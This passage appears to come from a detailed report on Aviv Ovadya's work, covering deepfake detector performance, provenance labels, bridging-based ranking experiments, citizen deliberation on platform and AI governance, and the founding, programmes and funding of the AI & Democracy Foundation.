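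They compared detectors partly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Open-source detectors scored between 0.87 and 1 on older academic collections, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on this one. The best commercial products correctly classified 78 per cent of videos, 82 per cent of images and 89 per cent of audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. They estimated that trained human analysts would be right at least 90 per cent of the time.

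*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos of political content that had circulated since 2018, mostly in the United States. Paid tools generally did better than free ones. The best commercial detector was right on 93.5 per cent of the images, but none of the three tested on video exceeded 77.3 per cent. Labelling every video fake would have scored higher, because most of them were fake. The sample is small, and the test dates from September 2025, so individual products may have improved since.

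Newer generators have made the task harder. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a test of detectors on 633 generated videos that five reviewers had all taken for real, each paired with a genuine video. The detectors performed close to chance, and one caught only 3.9 per cent of the fakes. The researchers had picked these videos because they fooled people, so the test covers hard cases, which are also the ones where newsrooms most need help.

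Leibowicz and colleagues worried that exposure would make good detectors less useful, but these results show that many free detectors fail on ordinary circulating media even when no forger has studied them. Restricting those would protect very little. The argument for restriction is stronger for the best commercial image detectors, but their price already excludes people whom a fair vetting scheme might admit.

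It may be more important to guard fresh examples of deepfakes than the detectors' designs. After Chandra and colleagues retrained an open-source video detector on part of their collection, its accuracy reached 75 per cent, close to that of the best commercial product. Forgers could use the collection too, so the researchers control access to it, releasing it only to people who are at research institutions or verifiably working on detection.

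### Provenance labels and contextualization engines

Leibowicz and colleagues also recommended "playing offense" by having the makers of synthesis tools mark their output. A deliberate mark is far easier to find than an accidental artifact. Such provenance labels can be metadata attached to the file, as in the C2PA standard, or an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID.

In practice, labels are often missing. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark in 36 of 200 images made with an OpenAI model and posted on X, and in none of 200 genuine images. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark when people posted the synthetic images, so the share should rise. None of the synthetic images had C2PA metadata, because X removes metadata on upload. A watermark is therefore strong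 evidence that an image is synthetic, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that it is genuine.

To complement detectors, Ovadya proposed the contextualization engine, a tool that helps readers find the origin and background of a claim or image and judge it for themselves. For example, a genuine photograph of burning ballot boxes might have a false caption. A detector could correctly rate the photograph as genuine, and a provenance label might confirm which camera took it, but a contextualization engine could show that it first appeared four years earlier in another country. Contextualization was among Ovadya's listed subjects by 2020, but he held overlapping positions, so the idea can't be firmly credited to the Project.

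Giving everyone access to such a tool should be less risky than giving everyone access to a detector, because the tool relies largely on public evidence that a forger can already see. Related tools now exist. *COVE* (2025) presents a system that predicts an image's true context and then uses it to judge the caption. When people used the predicted context on a small scale, it helped them check new captions for the same image. Community notes, which X and Meta use to add background to posts, are among the most promising tools of this type, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Web Needs a Context Layer Built on a Shared Protocol*.

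In the test by Lin and colleagues, the chatbot GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.85 on videos, against 0.78 for the best commercial detector. They suggest that paid chatbots benefit from searching for information online. That advantage would disappear with a fake that nobody has written about yet. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, could not identify AI-generated media, even when they had produced it themselves.

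Context tools share this weakness, and they can also repeat falsehoods, since some of the web captions that COVE retrieves may be wrong. These tools are most useful for old images with new captions, so the newspaper with an hour-old clip would still have to call the candidate.

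## From misinformation to democratic decisions about AI

Detectors and context tools deal with material that is already circulating. From 2021 Ovadya worked increasingly on what platforms reward people for making, and on who should decide what gets rewarded. By 2024 he was asking who should decide how AI companies build and run their systems, and the charity behind the Project had been renamed the AI & Democracy Foundation.

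In a 2018 essay, Ovadya called for a change in what the market for information rewards. He developed the point in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). Platforms such as Facebook and TikTok rank posts largely by engagement, meaning the clicks, shares and comments they expect a post to attract. Ovadya argued that this rewards divisive behaviour with attention. A platform could still do this after removing every deepfake. Because people can turn attention into money and power, ranking also helps determine which politicians and journalists succeed.

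Changing the ranking raises the question of who has the right to change it. Ovadya wanted the people affected to decide. In the abstract of a June 2022 talk, *Towards Platform Democracy*, he named this as one motive for his work on democratic processes. In 2023 he extended the argument to AI, because he thought the technology was advancing much faster than anyone's ability to govern it.

### Ranking by approval across groups

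Bridging-based ranking orders content by approval across groups that usually disagree. Suppose a platform has two groups of 100 people each, and they vote on two posts:

| Post | Approvals in group 1 | Approvals in group 2 | Total | Lower group's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 25 | 120 | 25 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 110 | 55 |

A ranks first by total approval, 120 to 110. B ranks first, 55 to 25, when each is ranked by the lower of its approval totals in the two groups. Under the second rule, A's author gains nothing from more approval in group 1 and has to win over people in group 2.

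This is one of several simple rules, which can rank the same posts differently. Suppose a post C has 90 approvals in group 1 and 50 in group 2. The lower-group rule still puts B first, but multiplying the two groups' approvals puts C first, by 4,500 to 3,025. A real platform also has to work out which groups to compare, since a country that divides by party on one issue may divide by religion or region on another.

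Ovadya thought the usual alternatives would leave the problem in place. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own ranking, or get one from an outside company, still rewards people who seek to divide unless some of those rankings favour bridging. In *Bridging Systems* (2023), Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a PhD student at King's College London, applied the idea beyond social media, to software for civic forums and to discussions with a human facilitator. They treated all three as ways of allocating attention. A facilitator has some of the same power as a social media feed because they choose who speaks next.

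*Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) raised a serious objection to an earlier version of the proposal. Austin Clyde, then a visiting research fellow at Harvard, agreed that engagement-based ranking was bad for democracy, but argued that a platform that optimized heavily for any measure of bridging might reduce polarization by softening or silencing dissent. He asked whether climate campaigners should tone down alarming news to please the other side, and wrote that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward". In the example above, a plea for an unpopular minority's rights, with 95 approvals in one group and 5 in the other, would rank below a soup recipe that both groups mildly liked.

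Ovadya and Thorburn say they want bridging systems to increase understanding and trust across divides and so make room for "productive conflict", which requires people to keep disagreeing. This answers Clyde about the goal, but not about what a particular formula will do. The lower-group rule can't distinguish a hateful post from an unwelcome truth if the other group rejects both. A system that rewarded careful reasoning on any side might do better, but someone would have to define careful reasoning.

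### A six-month test

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several such systems on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied to their feeds. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the long term, so the change is equivalent to reversing roughly two and a half years of growth.

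The alternative closest to the lower-group rule, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Its estimated effect was in the right direction but was not statistically significant on its own. Two other alternatives did have statistically significant effects. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning while demoting insults and moral outrage, and the other added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. The experiment is therefore better evidence for changing feeds in general than for ranking by cross-group approval.

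Even the pooled result needs some caution. The effect on polarization passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, but polarization was one of ten outcomes the team had committed to examining, so the result could be a fluke. An earlier experiment on X found a similar change, of 2.1 points, which makes that less likely. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy between the parties, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

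The commercial cost looked small. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Thorburn and Ovadya had written for Nieman Lab in 2023 that nobody yet knew how much bridging conflicted with engagement. These results suggest that the extent of the conflict varies by platform.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it could not change what people posted. The researchers expect a bigger effect if a platform changes everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new incentives. That seems reasonable, but the softening that worries Clyde would happen through the same adaptation.

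### Platform democracy

Ovadya had already proposed who should make such choices in *Towards Platform Democracy*, which the Belfer Center published in October 2021, seven months before the report on ranking. He objected that company executives were making decisions about the speech of billions of people, under heavy pressure from partisan and authoritarian governments. He thought giving those governments more control would also be risky, since political leaders have an incentive to use it to stay in power. He proposed that companies put divisive policy questions to representative deliberations, whose members are chosen by lottery to mirror the population.

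Suppose a platform is deciding whether to let political advertisers target people by neighbourhood. An independent organisation selects a few hundred users by lottery, pays them and covers costs such as childcare, so that busy or poorer people can take part. The members read briefing material, question experts and campaigners, and discuss the options with trained facilitators, often for 40 hours or more in total, then recommend a rule. They have no donors to please or election to win, and the company gets a policy it can defend as the public's considered choice.

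Ovadya helped Twitter set up a pilot, which stalled when the company was sold in 2022. Meta ran a series of pilots, the largest covering 32 countries and 19 languages. Ovadya thought Meta's process was far from perfect, including in how democratic it was, but a valuable first step.

### Deliberation across borders

Ovadya (2023) argued in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, an October essay in the Journal of Democracy, that democratic processes should decide which AI powers to centralise and which to spread. He saw two bad futures. In one, a few companies or authoritarian states control extremely powerful AI systems. In the other, everyone has unrestricted access to them, and somebody uses one to do massive, irreversible harm.

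Ovadya argued that democratic decisions about AI should cross borders, since one country's choices can affect all the others. Because of the access ratchet, publishing one powerful model could permanently affect people everywhere who had no say in it. Governments and companies with different values are also racing to build systems that follow those values, and he feared they would drop safety measures to win.

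The world has no electorate to settle these disputes, but a lottery can in principle draw a representative group from any population, including the world's. Machine translation makes it cheaper for members to talk to each other. Ovadya suggested that one AI company, or several together, could convene such a group every quarter to revise the principles their models follow. The United Nations could convene others on questions such as biosecurity. He wanted global agreements only on matters that significantly affect everyone.

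The practical difficulties are large. If organisers filled 500 seats in proportion to population, about 90 members would come from India, about 20 from the United States and probably none from Iceland. The US government seems very unlikely to accept that group's decisions about American AI companies. Ovadya offered deliberation as a complement to ordinary diplomacy, so his proposal doesn't require governments to obey the results, but its influence depends on their willingness to listen.

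He also thought China might take part, because such processes don't directly threaten its leaders as long as they control how the proceedings are broadcast at home. Conceding that control would weaken the process's legitimacy, which he argues elsewhere in the essay depends partly on letting the wider public follow how people like themselves reached their conclusions.

### When the company keeps the last word

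A company that commissions a deliberation can usually choose the question, pay the organisers and decide what to do with the answer. It can ask about something harmless and ignore advice that would cost it money. *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint, Up to a Point* describes a similar danger with Meta's Oversight Board, the panel that reviews the company's content decisions. Such a body can protect Meta from criticism by creating an appearance of oversight. The board's members are appointed, whereas Ovadya wants people chosen by lottery. But a lottery alone doesn't stop a company from using a deliberation in the same way. Gowder (2023), in *Platform Democracy Now!*, proposes several layers of councils working across the whole platform economy, which would be harder for a single company to steer.

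Ovadya's answer is a scale called Democracy Levels, which he and his colleagues first presented in the 2024 workshop paper *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*. A fuller version followed in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The scale runs from level 0, where one authority decides unilaterally, to level 5, full democratic governance. It rates decisions in a particular area, so a company could score well for how it sets rules on political content and zero for how it decides when to release a new model. Companies can use the scale to plan improvements, and outsiders can use it to hold them to account.

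If an AI company asks 500 people what its chatbot should tell teenagers about dieting, but picks the question itself and may discard the answer, it gives up very little power, however well the discussion goes. It gives up more if it must adopt the answer, and still more if someone else can call the next meeting and set its subject. A published rating would make it harder to present the first arrangement as democracy, but it could not force the company to give up more power.

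The AI & Democracy Foundation (AIDF) hopes to help AI companies work towards "irrevocable governance commitments" over time, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. High-stakes decisions would then automatically require democratic participation. Until companies make such commitments, the objection that they can ignore the results still holds.

### Whose work this was

Most of this work came out of Ovadya's fellowships and other posts:

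| Work | Date | Ovadya's affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Platform Democracy* | October 2021 | Fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center |
| *Bridging-Based Ranking* | May 2022 | Fellow at the Belfer Center; his biography in it also mentions the Project |
| *Bridging Systems* | January 2023 | Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Project |
| *Reimagining Democracy for AI* | October 2023 | The newDemocracy Foundation, the Centre for the Governance of AI and two Harvard centres; also named as a founder of AIDF |
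| Democracy Levels | 2024–25 | AIDF, which lists the framework among its own work |

*Bridging Systems* is the only one of these papers that lists the Project as an author's affiliation, so only it counts as the Project's work, though work on it began during Ovadya's Belfer fellowship.

### A new organisation in an old charity

Ovadya told readers of his newsletter, *Reimagining Technology*, that he had "started a new organization" to speed up the work he had been writing about, and that it was hiring. AIDF says it is the same legal entity as the Project. Both statements can be true, because a charity can take on a new name, purpose and staff without creating a new corporation. Keeping the old corporation would also have meant Ovadya did not have to apply again for tax exemption, though he has not given this as his reason.

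The change dates from about spring 2024. An undated biography from DemocracyNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes AIDF as "soon to be launched". The Org, a directory of company staff, lists Ovadya as AIDF's chief executive from March 2024. By 13 September, AIDF had an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects for public life. The exact date the charity formally adopted the name is not established.

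The Project aimed to protect the information ecosystem from irreversible harm. AIDF's mission, according to its About page, is to ensure that trustworthy democratic processes for major decisions about society are "available and empowered when needed". This mission extends well beyond information, and it involves building institutions that can make many kinds of decision rather than preventing a particular kind of damage. Deepfakes and media literacy are no longer part of the mission.

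Some of Ovadya's earlier reasoning carries over to AIDF. In 2016 he thought platforms had incentives to neglect the quality of information. AIDF now argues that politicians and companies have incentives to avoid the decisions AI requires, partly because these might mean giving up power. AIDF also shares his earlier fear of acting too late.

### The board, the team and the programmes

The board consists of Ovadya, Robin Whitmore, Evan Shapiro and Alex Feerst. The organisation once had one known member, but its About page now lists eleven people on the team, including Ovadya and Thorburn.

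AIDF mostly doesn't run deliberations itself. It advises funders, companies and governments, and connects them with organisations that do. Its page for funders describes a map of the tools and research that democratic processes still lack, and a network, run with DemocracyNext, for people who build or study deliberation technology. Another programme, Case Law for AI, borrows from how courts use past cases. According to its *Adoption* page, the foundation is exploring whether a collection of judgments on specific examples could convey the public's views to an AI system better than general principles can.

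Two more programmes are part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million effort run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA lists Ovadya as leader of one of six teams studying how Safeguarded AI's technical work should fit into society. Safeguarded AI began as an attempt to prove mathematically that an AI system meets a written safety specification. But mathematics can't determine what the specification should require. If an AI system helps to run an electricity grid, for example, somebody has to decide how much risk of a blackout is acceptable, and whether hospitals should pay more for a lower risk. AIDF designs deliberations to answer such questions, and also studies how AI companies could build democratic accountability into their structures.

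ARIA has since changed strategy and cancelled the part of the programme that would have awarded £18 million for developing the machine learning itself. AIDF still lists both of its projects.

### Money since 2024

According to Impala, Thoughtful Tech Project Inc had revenue of about $1 million and expenses of $207,200 in the 2024 filing year. About 96 per cent of the revenue came from a single grant of $990,000, which Impala attributes to Legacy Global Programs. It is unclear whether Legacy Global Programs was passing on another donor's money.

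Impala's figures also show how small the charity had been. It ended the year with net assets of $833,000 after a surplus of $823,500, so it must have started with roughly $10,000. Its year-end reserves would have covered four years of spending at the 2024 rate, but probably far fewer with its present team.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names a second funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It lists $195,000 from him for AIDF's general support, with Thoughtful Tech Project, Inc. as the receiving charity. The fund had awarded $110,000 as an early grant before the round ended. Three panels could recommend money for each applicant, and the one concerned with fairness recommended the whole amount. The fund cautions that some listed recommendations may not become final grants.

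ARIA set aside £3.4 million for the whole funding call, but AIDF's share is not established.

In 2024 Ovadya also helped distribute about $200,000 that was not part of AIDF's income. The money came from the Mina Foundation, and he distributed it as a research director of Metagov, a nonprofit that studies how online communities govern themselves, according to its *Project Update* (2026). Metagov's record of the programme lists grants to 14 of 51 applicants and small stipends for seven more teams. Each funded team had to make its deliberation software export and import data in a common format, so that a city could collect opinions with one tool and analyse them with another. By 2026 more than 30 teams and individuals were working through Metagov on making these tools compatible.
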